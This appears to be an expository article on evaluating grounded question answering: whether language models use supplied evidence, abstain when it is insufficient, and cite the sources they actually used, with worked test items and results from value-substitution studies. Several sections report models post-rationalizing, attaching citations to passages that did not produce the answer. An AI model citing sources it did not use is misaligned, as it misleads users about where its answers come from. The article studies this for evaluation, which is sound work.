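# Testing whether language models use the evidence they are given and abstain when there is none

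## What it means for an answer to use supplied evidence

Grounded question answering is the task of answering a question from documents or records that come with it, such as web pages found by a search engine, a company's contracts, a patient's notes or a table of measurements. The supplied evidence is whatever text, tables or data appear in the model's input alongside the question. A language model can also answer from its parametric memory, which is the many facts it has learned from very large amounts of training text and holds in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can state these facts even when its input contains no documents.

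Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the most common form of the task, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In their system, a retriever searched 21 million short Wikipedia passages for those closest to the question, and a generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, read the passages and the question and wrote the answer. Part of the appeal was that people can inspect and update documents more easily than a model's parameters. Current systems mostly keep this design and paste the search results into the input of a large general-purpose model.

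From the start, answers mixed retrieved text with what the model had learned in training. On Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions, the 2020 system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this in the system's favour, since a program that can only copy words out of passages would have scored zero. The system also used both sources within a single sentence. When it wrote about Hemingway, one retrieved passage had the most influence at the start of a book title, and after that no passage mattered more than another. Without any passages, the generator completed *The Sun Also Rises* when given the words "The Sun".

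Many current systems also cite and abstain. A citation links a statement in the answer to a passage in the evidence. A system abstains when it declines to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) gives the basic rule that a model should answer when the context contains enough to support the answer and otherwise abstain. If the answer depends on two facts and the context contains only one, the model should normally abstain. It should answer once the context contains both, and adding an irrelevant passage should make no difference.

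"Enough" here concerns the evidence alone. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, give the example of a model asked for the chief executive of P&G, with passages about the company's products and partnerships that never name the person. The model may well produce a plausible name from memory, and in this task it should not. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) puts the requirement into a number, the log-odds between the correct answer g and the fixed reply "Insufficient information.":

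m = log p(g | q, C) − log p(abstain | q, C)

where q is the question and C the supplied context. The margin m should be positive when C supports g and negative when it does not, however easily the model can recall g. Memory may help a model interpret a passage, but it cannot stand in for one. By this standard the 11.8% that counted as a strength in 2020 are errors. Neither view is wrong. A general assistant ought to draw on what it learned in training, and a system that reports what is in a patient's notes ought not to fill the gaps from elsewhere.

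### One answer, two origins

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example. A model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers that the capital is Berlin and cites document 1.

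The model may have taken the answer from document 1. But nearly any language model can name the capital of Germany without documents, so it may equally have produced "Berlin" from memory and then cited a passage that happened to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reply would be identical in both cases, including the citation.

The usual checks therefore pass the answer in both cases. An accuracy check compares the answer with a reference, which is "Berlin". A citation check, now often done by a second model that judges whether one text follows from another, finds the statement in document 1. This check would catch a citation to the nightlife document, but it cannot show where "Berlin" came from, because everything it examines is identical in the two cases.

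The checks fail here because a source can support a statement without having influenced the model to write it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative from contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborating source supports the statement, whether or not the model ever processed it, while a contributing source influenced the model to write it. Their account of contributive attribution mainly concerns training data, but the distinction also applies to documents in the input. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use it that way in *Cited but Unused*. They argue that readers take a citation to mean both that the passage supports the statement and that the statement came from the passage, but the standard checks examine only the support.

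Product documentation usually promises less than readers assume. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for that feature of its Claude models, offers "the exact passages that support each claim", but a passage can support a claim without the model having used it. In the worked example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the question asks about the colours of grass and sky. A correct, properly cited reply doesn't show that the model used the document, because it could have answered without it. A model can also use material that it cannot cite. Developers can attach a title and some background to each document, and the model reads both, but citations cannot point to either. An answer that came from a title must therefore go uncited or carry a citation to something else.

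Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that an instruction-tuned model and three search agents trained from it post-rationalize roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. Before researchers can measure this, they need a definition of evidence use that does not depend on how the answer looks.

### Use as a causal relation

Y(q, E) is the answer a model gives to question q when it has evidence E. The model uses E if changing E alone changes Y to match the new evidence.

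"Alone" means that the question, the instructions, the document numbering and the settings for choosing words stay the same. If a model chooses its words partly at random, Y can vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so experimenters either turn the randomness off or compare how often each answer appears.

"In the way E dictates" is the stricter half. Suppose an experimenter edits document 1 so that it names Hamburg as the capital. If the answer becomes "Hamburg", it has followed the evidence. If it becomes "Munich", the edit had an effect, but one that nothing in the document calls for, and a test that counted any change as success would wrongly pass it. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same line with two terms from mathematics. An invariant output stays the same when the input changes, and an equivariant output changes correspondingly. Their method renames the people, places and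 organisations in a problem, using invented names such as "Elian Voss", and then translates the model's new answer back through the renaming. If π is the renaming, ŷ the original answer and ŷ^π the answer to the renamed problem, they require

π⁻¹(ŷ^π) = ŷ

They also rename things in the question, so their approach is close to the definition above but doesn't strictly fit it. It still requires the answer to change to match the substitution.

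A model's outputs alone are not enough to show that it used the evidence. Let ∅ stand for no evidence. For a well-known fact such as the capital of Germany, Y(q, ∅) and Y(q, E) are both "Berlin", as they would be if the model ignored the document entirely. Even a thousand correct, well-cited answers to such questions would agree with their passages if the model had ignored every passage, because the answers and the passages have a common cause. Both the document and the training text name Berlin because it is the capital of Germany. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) raises a similar objection to measures that score a source by its resemblance to the answer, since any passage relevant to the question will resemble a good answer whether or not the model used it.

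*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general principle, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An observed association between A and B fits equally well with A causing B and with something else causing both. Changing A and watching B can separate the two explanations. The paper gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can't be told apart by looking or weighing but can be with a magnet. Editing document 1 serves the same purpose as the magnet. The document no longer matches the fact, so the two possible sources of the answer would now produce different words.

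Such an edit can provide stronger evidence that a model used the document than that it ignored it. If the model answers "Hamburg", the answer almost certainly came from the document. If it answers "Berlin" even though the document names Hamburg, it may have ignored the document, or it may have processed it and rejected it as false. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiments, where a model that used a passage but still resisted the edit would count as answering from memory.

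From here on, "probe" means an experiment of this kind, which alters the input and compares the outputs. In the field, the word has an older and more common use, in the term "probing classifier". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines this as a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a larger model's activations (the numbers it computes on its way to an output). If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the larger model may not use it, which Belinkov treats as a main limitation of the method. For example, a classifier that could read "document 1 names Berlin" off a model's activations would not show whether the model used that document to answer the question about the capital of Germany.

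Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that even experiments that vary the inputs are not enough, because faithful citation cannot be observed from inputs and outputs alone and testing for it requires intervening on the model's internals. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each of a set of simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones switched the citation on or off. When the question was about Uganda's capital and the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the citation depended heavily on the model matching "Uganda" in the question to "Uganda" in the document. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most influential. They conclude that citing may happen alongside answering rather than follow from it.

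The objection holds for any single output, as the Berlin example shows. It has less force against pairs of outputs, since Y(q, E) and Y(q, E′) can differ only because of the change from E to E′. Input experiments cannot show how the evidence had its effect. But to decide whether to trust a system's answers, one mostly needs to know whether they depend on the evidence, and anyone can test that without access to the model's internals. Still, if citing and answering can work separately inside a model, testing one reveals little about the other, so each needs its own test.

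### Three separate questions

The tests answer three questions:

1. Does the answer follow the evidence?
2. Does the model abstain when the evidence does not settle the question?
3. Does the citation name the source that the answer used?

Published results suggest that no single competence explains performance on all three, so a model that does well on one may not do well on the others.

In *EviScope*, Deswal (2026) asked models 40 reading-comprehension questions, each with four sets of passages: the supporting passage alone, the supporting passage among irrelevant ones, the irrelevant passages alone, and the supporting passage with one that contradicted it. Each model answered under a plain prompt and under a second prompt that told it to classify the evidence before responding. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was 74% accurate under both prompts when the evidence supported an answer. When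 the supporting passage was removed, it abstained on all 40 questions under the plain prompt but on only 8 under the second prompt. In the cases where it failed to abstain, it mostly didn't answer from memory. For example, it correctly dated the Sichuan earthquake to 2008 when given the supporting passage, but reported a conflict between sources when that passage was removed, although the remaining passages gave no competing date.

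Llama 3.1 8B went wrong elsewhere. Under the same classifying prompt it abstained on 36 of the 40 questions without support, which is good. But when a contradicting passage arrived it answered 31 of the 40 anyway, giving 2008 for the earthquake with a document in its input that dated it to 2010. The evidence had changed and the answer had not changed with it. (Memory need not be to blame, since the supporting passage was still there too.)

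A model can also score well on abstention by answering less often, and one that always abstained would get a perfect score. Nguyen and colleagues found a partial version of this problem when they tested existing methods on GPT-5.1. Prompted directly, the model abstained on only 5% of the items in FaithEval, a benchmark with unanswerable and misleading contexts. Adding a check for whether the evidence was sufficient raised that to 71%. On MIRAGE, a collection of ordinary factual questions, the same check made the system abstain half the time, and accuracy fell from 91% to 45%.

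Whether an answer cites the passages is also separate from whether it follows them and whether it is correct. Abbas and colleagues replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. The smallest model they tried, Qwen2.5-0.5B, followed the altered passages most consistently, repeating the original value in only about 1% of the cases they could decide. But it attached a citation to only 58 of the 491 answers that followed the passages. Qwen2.5-7B cited often, but sometimes it cited passages that contradicted its answer. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, with passages altered to read 1866, it answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, with passages altered to read 1967, it answered 1967 and cited passages again. The iPhone answer is historically false, but it follows the evidence and correctly credits the passages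 for the date.

A model can even pass a citation test because it answers instead of abstaining. Van Dort and Heuss's prompt tells the model to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, when the document is irrelevant. A model that follows this instruction correctly indicates that its answer did not come from the document, but it would fail a task that requires abstention.

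## Building test items that differ only in their evidence

A test item consists of one question, several versions of the evidence for it, and the correct response to each version. Building an item takes five steps:

1. Choose a question with one checkable answer.
2. Ask the model the question without any evidence, which gives the closed-book baseline.
3. Write the versions of the evidence.
4. Search each version for leaks, meaning traces of an answer that the version should not contain.
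5. Have people work out the correct response to each version without seeing the intended one.

### Choosing questions and finding out what the model knows

A program should be able to mark the answers, because a judge that has to interpret them adds its own errors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, built items from scientific papers and kept only questions whose answer is a name, a number, a yes or no, a direction, a comparison or a short fixed list. They stored the accepted spellings with each answer and marked a reply wrong if it gave both the old and the new answer without choosing between them. Abbas and colleagues dropped any question that contained the value they meant to change, because they could not edit the question.

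These limits exclude a lot of material. Abbas and colleagues' method works only when a number appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of answers had such a number on ASQA, a set of factual questions, but only 16.5% did on ELI5, which asks for long explanations. Results from such items therefore apply more to dates and quantities than to explanations.

The closed-book baseline shows which answers the model can supply from memory. Some researchers use it to remove questions that models already know. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, first tested three models on all 1,604 questions without the documents, then removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. Other researchers keep every question and divide them by whether the model knew the answer. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this to count how often a false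 passage made a model give up an answer it had got right without documents.

Removing questions a model already knows makes sense in a test of reading, but not in a test of whether memory overrides evidence, because that can happen only on those questions. Separating known from unknown questions keeps both, but gives each model a different set of known questions. Of 1,000 English medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly without documents and Mistral-7B answered 541, so their rates of giving up a correct answer are measured on different questions. Some of the 541 were probably lucky guesses, since the exam is multiple choice.

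A baseline also goes out of date, so each new model needs its own closed-book run. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, give the example of MuSiQue, whose designers wrote its questions in 2021 so that models could not answer them without the text. Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% on them with no documents (on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer).

### One item in seven versions

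The item below is about an invented footbridge. The question is "In what year did the Orsley footbridge open?" The instructions tell the model to answer only from the documents, to reply "Cannot be determined" if they don't settle the question, and to report any disagreement between them. Titles are in italics.

| Version | Evidence | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *Orsley footbridge.* The Orsley footbridge crosses the River Tamble. It opened in 1964. The council repainted it in 1987, when it had been open for 23 years. It is 41 metres long. | 1964 |
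| Value substituted | *Orsley footbridge.* The Orsley footbridge crosses the River Tamble. It opened in 1971. The council repainted it in 1987, when it had been open for 16 years. It is 41 metres long. | 1971 |
| Answer-bearing sentence removed | *Orsley footbridge.* The Orsley footbridge crosses the River Tamble. The council repainted it in 1987. It is 41 metres long. | Cannot be determined |
| Evidence replaced by off-topic text | *Pell Street library.* The Pell Street library lends books and maps. Its reading room has 30 desks. Members may borrow six items at a time for three weeks. It closes early on Sundays. | Cannot be determined |
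| Distractor added | *Orsley footbridge.* The Orsley footbridge crosses the River Tamble. It opened in 1964. The council repainted it in 1987, when it had been open for 23 years. It is 41 metres long. *Calder Mill footbridge.* The Calder Mill footbridge also crosses the River Tamble. It opened in 1958. | 1964 |
| Contradiction added | *Orsley footbridge.* The Orsley footbridge crosses the River Tamble. It opened in 1964. The council repainted it in 1987, when it had been open for 23 years. It is 41 metres long. *River Tamble bridges.* The River Tamble has only four bridges. The Orsley footbridge opened in 1971. | The documents disagree: 1964 or 1971 |
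| Placebo edit | *Orsley footbridge.* The Orsley footbridge crosses the River Tamble. It opened in 1964. The council repainted it in 1987, when it had been open for 23 years. It is 47 metres long. | 1964 |

The sentence "It opened in 1964" is the positive observation, the statement that settles the question. The removed version omits both this sentence and the words about 23 years, because a reader could otherwise subtract 23 from 1987. Both deletions are needed to meet the standard of strict evidence absence. The removed version deliberately keeps the date of the repainting, so that a model that takes the wrong date from the document, and answers "1987", can be distinguished from one that answers from memory.

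The contradicting document follows Deswal's six rules for such passages. It must be grammatical, answer the question directly with a different answer of the same type, contradict the supporting passage and leave out the original answer. Where possible, it should alter the sentence that contains the answer. It must also not hint at a conflict with phrases such as "contrary to other reports", because a model could then flag the conflict without comparing the documents.

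The correct responses depend on the instructions. Zhou and colleagues ran their items under a strict instruction, which made the documents the main source even when they looked mistaken, and a soft one, which let the model overrule them. If the footbridge were real and the model knew it had opened in 1964, answering "1964" to the substituted version would be wrong under the strict instruction and acceptable under the soft one. Unless the instructions specify whether the model may overrule the documents, an item has no correct response to mark against.

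### Real facts and invented ones

The Orsley footbridge is fictional, so no model can have learned its opening date in training. The item is therefore good for testing abstention, since any year given for the off-topic version is a guess. It also helps find mistakes in the test itself. If models keep answering "1964" to the removed version, the date is probably still somewhere in the input. But the item cannot show whether a model would favor evidence over what it learned in training, because no model has learned a date for this bridge. Testing that requires a real fact that the model has learned.

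Invented facts have another drawback. When a model fails on them, Gu and colleagues point out, the task may have been too hard, or the model may have lacked background knowledge that it usually relies on. Their solution was to build two collections of documents with the same facts and sentence structure, one with real names and one with invented names, and to measure

KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is performance with the real names, P_S is performance with the invented ones, and KA is the advantage that comes from knowing the real world. Without documents, P_S should be close to zero on questions like these. If it is not, something in the questions gives the answers away.

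In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with documents checked by hand. They started from 100 texts on famous topics, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, and wrote 12 questions for each. Some questions were extractive (the text states the answer), and others required arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference. For a third of the questions, the text did not contain the answer and the correct response was to refuse. They then made ten fictitious copies of each text by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and numbers, and changed the questions to match.

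Rules kept the copies coherent. Figures still added up to their totals, events stayed in order, and new numbers stayed near the old ones to avoid impossible values, such as a lifespan of 800 years. The researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the invented names did not exist. They also toned down descriptions that could identify the original, such as "the greatest sprinter", because these would clash with the invented name.

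They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, Qwen3.5-27B and 35B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B. On extractive questions whose answer changed with the replacements, all nine were less accurate with the fictitious documents. The drop ranged from 1.9 percentage points for Llama to 9.3 for OLMo-3-7B-Think and was statistically significant for six models. Both versions of the documents stated the answer, so familiarity with the subject affected accuracy even when the models only had to look up a stated fact.

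The old, factual answer accounted for at most 1% of the models' failures on the extractive questions. The new names might have removed the cue for recalling it, so the researchers also tested four models on reasoning questions that kept the real names and replaced only the numbers and dates. The old answer still made up only 2% to 3% of failures. Even so, memory could have helped with the factual documents by supplying answers that a model failed to find in the text. Unfamiliar names may also be harder to handle, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

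There is only weak and mixed evidence that models refuse more readily when they cannot rely on memory. On reasoning questions that the text did not answer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused correctly 4.2 points more often with fictitious documents and Gemma 2.3 points more often, but OLMo-3-7B-Think did so 5.5 points less often. The other six models changed by less than 3 points, some up and some down. A test of abstention built only on invented facts may therefore give similar results to one built on real facts, but it is hard to be sure from these data.

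### Edits that change more than the fact

An edit can easily make a document contradict itself. This would happen if the footbridge's opening date were changed from 1964 to 1971 but the text still said it had been open for 23 years in 1987. A model that then answers "1964" may have worked it out from the text. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues first collect the sentence that contains the answer and every sentence that depends on it, then edit only those sentences. A changed number must keep its unit and precision, and it must agree with any table that repeats it. The links between names are less obvious. When Gu and colleagues rename Toronto as Metrovale, they must also change the University of Toronto to the University of Metrovale. Nguyen and colleagues first replace every mention of a name with a placeholder such as "Person_1" and then fill in the new name everywhere at once, which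 makes it harder to miss a mention.

Edits can also make a text implausible. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), an early use of value substitution, replaced every occurrence of the answer with another entity of the same type, for example one person with another. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) argues that a substitute of the right type can still be unreasonable in its context. A model is more likely to read such a value and reject it, and Abbas and colleagues found that models kept the true date more often when the false one was further from it. Their program could also turn a date before 1600 into an impossible one, because it did not recognise such dates as years. The remedy is to choose values close to the original, as with 1964 and 1971.

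Length is harder to hold constant. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, Du (2026) took questions that the small model Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly and tried to repair the answers by adding missing evidence or deleting irrelevant passages. Adding evidence lengthened the input by about 57 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and deleting passages shortened it by about 451, so either edit might have worked only because it changed the length. Du therefore compared each with a sham edit, which put irrelevant text of the same length in the same position. Adding real evidence repaired 22.3 percentage points more of the failures than adding sham text, and deleting irrelevant passages repaired 10.1 points more than swapping them for other irrelevant text. Most of the Orsley versions already have similar length controls. The off-topic text has 30 words, like the original, and the distractor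 and the contradiction add 13 words each, not counting titles. The removed version is 12 words short, but a neutral sentence about the bridge could make up the difference.

Even with all this controlled, a model may change its answer simply because the input changed. In examples from *perturber* (2026), a doubled space or a typo in a multiple-choice science question turned a correct answer into a wrong one, although a separate model had judged the two wordings equivalent. A changed answer therefore does not prove that the model responded to the changed fact. Because these examples were selected, they do not show how often this happens.

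The placebo edit measures this background instability. It should resemble the real edit as closely as possible, so the Orsley placebo replaces one number with another. If a different model rewrites the passages, it should also rewrite some without changing any facts. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar control for pictures. The researchers used an image editor to remove objects, then ran it on the same pictures with an instruction to preserve everything. Under one of the two ways of prompting, this edit alone changed 3.6% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers. Removing an object changed clearly more.

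Xu and colleagues used paraphrases to control for the effect of rewriting the evidence. A Qwen3-4B model they had trained to imitate a larger one was 52.4% accurate with the original papers, 51.9% with paraphrased evidence and 39.2% with a substituted value. Rewriting alone therefore seems to have done little harm on average. But an average can hide answers that changed from right to wrong and others that changed from wrong to right, so it is safer to compare the answers item by item.

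### Leaks and blind checks

A leak can make a test mislabel a response. If a model finds the original value in some overlooked place and repeats it, the model has used the evidence. But it appears to have answered from memory in the substituted version, and without evidence in the removed version.

Abbas and colleagues found such a leak in their own value-substitution experiment. At first their program changed the bodies of the passages but not the titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could have a body that said 2029, and a model that answered "2016" might have read the heading. Between 31% and 95% of the cases labelled as memory still showed the true value in a title or the question.

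The researchers corrected the program to change titles as well and discarded items whose question contained the value. This roughly halved the measured rates, though the size of the drop varied. On ASQA, the share of answers labelled as memory fell from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 14.7% to 4.5% on ELI5 and from 16.2% to 2.4% on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, but the corrected figures for these two datasets are based on only four and three cases, respectively. The leak had produced similar rates before the correction, all between 12% and 22%, which the researchers first took for a stable finding across datasets.

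A search for leaks should therefore cover everything the model receives, including titles, captions, other passages and the metadata of any data files. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), an agent detected a swap from a stored file name. A text search for "1964" will miss "23 years before 1987". To catch such indirect references, Xu and colleagues have a checker answer the question from the edited document alone and require it to reach the new answer.

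Some faults still get through, so people need to check the items. Zhou and colleagues had two annotators independently judge each of 1,000 edited passages, with a third settling disagreements. The annotators checked whether the passage supported the new answer, kept the original relation between the things it described, read fluently and no longer revealed the old answer. Only 88.1% passed all four checks. Discarding the rest barely changed the main result. The difference between the strict and soft instructions in how often models adopted the false answer went from 12.3 to 12.8 points. The title leak affected results far more, probably because Abbas and colleagues were measuring a single rate, while Zhou and colleagues were comparing two instructions on the same passages, so many of the faults would have affected both sides equally.

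The checkers should see only the question and the documents, as Deswal's did, and work out the correct response from those. Someone who knows that a version is supposed to lack the answer is less likely to notice that the title contains it. A blind round of annotation exposed the leak in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues. Annotators disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 cases, and the unedited titles caused 15 of those disagreements.

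Researchers should also do the check before they test the models. Xu and colleagues review each pair of documents without seeing any model's output, and once testing has begun they discard ambiguous pairs rather than repair them. Otherwise, researchers might be tempted to repair only the items on which a model gave an unwelcome answer.

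## Changing a fact in the evidence to see whether the answer follows

Value substitution starts from an answer that a model has already given. The experimenter makes the evidence state a different value, asks the question again and sees which value comes back. Abbas and colleagues ran the test at some scale on factual questions with Wikipedia passages. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the question with the passages and record the answer.
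2. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. Ask again, with everything else unchanged.
5. Sort the second answer by what it contains: the new value, the old value, both or neither.

An answer with only the new value followed the passages, since the model could hardly have found a false date anywhere else. An answer with only the old value came from memory, as long as step 3 left no copy behind. The rate of answering from memory is then

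rate = old / (old + new)

Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value 35 times and gave the new one 391 times, so its rate is 35 / (35 + 391), or 8.2%.

The formula leaves out many answers. Abbas and colleagues put 800 questions to each model, and only 542 to 613 of the answers contained a value they could edit. They then discarded 19% to 24% of those cases as undecided. If the discarded cases differ from the rest, the rate is biased, and the test provides no way to check. The rate can also look alarming when old and new values are both rare. A model that gave 5 old values, 5 new ones and 90 answers with neither would score 50%, though the main problem would be that the edit had disrupted its answers. Reports of the rate should therefore include the share of "neither" answers.

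### Where the method comes from

Longpre and colleagues introduced both the substitution and the ratio in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their opening example uses a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. They changed Germany to Taiwan in the passage and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, but the model still answered Germany. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly with the original passage, so that they could attribute a wrong second answer to the edit.

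Their models were versions of T5, an early language model that they trained further on Natural Questions. Much of the measured memory came from that training. For one T5 model the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. On the training questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

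They also examined a sample of 40 "neither" answers. The model had made up about half of them. When a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", for example, it answered "the oiled bird". But a fifth were old or new values that the program had failed to match, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". As a control, they replaced some names with another name for the same person, such as Saint Peter with Simon Peter. At least 15% of the answers then matched neither name, although nothing in the passage had become false.

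These models read one passage at a time. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* extended the test to a system that read many. After the researchers altered every passage that contained the answer, 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory. When they altered only some, the system tended to give the original answer, which is one reason to replace the value in every passage that contains it.

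### How often six models answered from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters. Each model received five passages per question and two worked examples of the citation format. Most of the false dates were 18 to 40 years from the true ones.

| Model | Old value kept, out of decided cases | Rate | 95% interval |
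|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

All six models followed the passages most of the time. Within the Qwen family, larger models did so more often, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the smallest and largest models, and the 3B, 7B and 14B models are hard to tell apart. Model family matters at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B kept the old value about twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B, which is almost the same size, and more often than the 14B Qwen model.

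Larger models may score higher simply because they know more, since a model cannot answer from memory if it never learned the fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models a single false sentence, such as one naming London as the capital of Poland, and then asked about the same fact. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often for all six kinds of fact. But some small models that seemed to follow the false sentence had no memorised answer to give instead. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of a single book when asked without any false sentence. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem with the ratio, which can be low either because the model trusts the passage or because it never knew the answer.

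As a closed-book baseline, Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without passages. The model kept the original value despite the edited passages in 13.2% of cases (29 of 220) when it could produce that value unaided, compared with 2.9% when it could not. Knowing the answer made the model much more likely to repeat it, but even then it usually gave the false date from the passages.

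The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 5.4% of the time with no worked examples and 12.6% with four. Varying the number of passages from one to ten made no clear difference. Fouilhé and colleagues found far larger effects with their single false sentences. Replacing a direct question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital by 95 percentage points. Inserting about 128 tokens of irrelevant text on plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the false sentence from 29% to 93%, while some Qwen3 and Ministral models followed it much less often.

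A rate from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to a model's general behavior. The single-sentence test also differs from ordinary grounded question answering. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same false claim, all 31 models followed it more often. This may partly explain why Abbas and colleagues, who used whole passages, found such low rates.

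### How far to move the value

The size of the edit changes the result as well. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test on two models with dates closer to the truth and further from it:

| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The questions and true answers stayed the same, but the rate for Qwen2.5-7B more than tripled because distant dates are easier to recognise as wrong. The choice of distance can also hide a difference between models. The larger model's rate was 1.85 times the smaller one's at 2 to 5 years, but only 1.08 times at 120 to 200 years.

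Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had found the same pattern in six models in *ClashEval*. They took 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and changed the answer in each document to several different degrees. The further the edited value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For example, one document gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. GPT-4o adopted the document's original 30 mg and also a false 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document was edited to give 3, 12 or 300 mg.

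Names have no obvious scale of distance, so researchers grade replacements by plausibility. Wu and colleagues changed "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" and "Blob Lawnface". In *Task Matters* (2025), one model wrote more and less plausible versions of passages that contradicted the tested model's knowledge, and other models checked the result. The most extreme replacement is a value of the wrong type. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a piece of text, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training.

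Small edits give a model the least reason to reject the passage. But a model that has learned a date only roughly may accept one that is three years off because it detects no conflict, so a low rejection rate on small edits does not prove that the model would follow the passage over a fact it has learned well. Testing both a small and a large edit takes little extra work and shows how much of the rejection rate is due to implausible values.

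### Answers that report the new value and object to it

Abbas and colleagues found that the largest model they tried, Qwen2.5-14B, often gave both the old answer and the new one, so its responses can't always be sorted into one or the other. When they altered passages to say that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, the model answered 2029, cited the passages, and added that the dates looked too late and might be a mistake in the information provided.

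The researchers called an answer conflict-flagged if it contained both values and objected to the source. Qwen2.5-14B gave 140 such answers, about a quarter of its records. Llama-3.1-8B gave five, Qwen2.5-7B gave one and the smaller models gave none. The researchers detected objections using a list of phrases they wrote after reading Qwen2.5-14B's answers, so they may have missed other models' ways of objecting. But Qwen2.5-14B also stood out in a check that ignored the phrases, with 58% of its undecided answers containing both values, compared with 16% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

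In about four fifths of the cases the larger model flagged, the false date was an ordinary year, not an impossible one, and the model could tell it was wrong only from what it already knew. The model flagged false dates more often when they were further from the true date, with 43 cases at a distance of 2 to 5 years and 193 at 120 to 200 years.

A two-way score has no suitable category for answers that flag a conflict, so the same set of answers can produce different scores depending on how these are counted. Qwen2.5-14B kept the old value without comment 56 times, gave the new value without objecting 224 times and flagged a conflict 140 times. Abbas and colleagues count the flagged answers as following the passages, which puts the share attributed to memory at 56 / 420, or 13.3%. Discarding them as undecided gives 56 / 280, or 20.0%. A program that only searched for the true date and counted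 every match as memory would give 196 / 420, or 46.7%.

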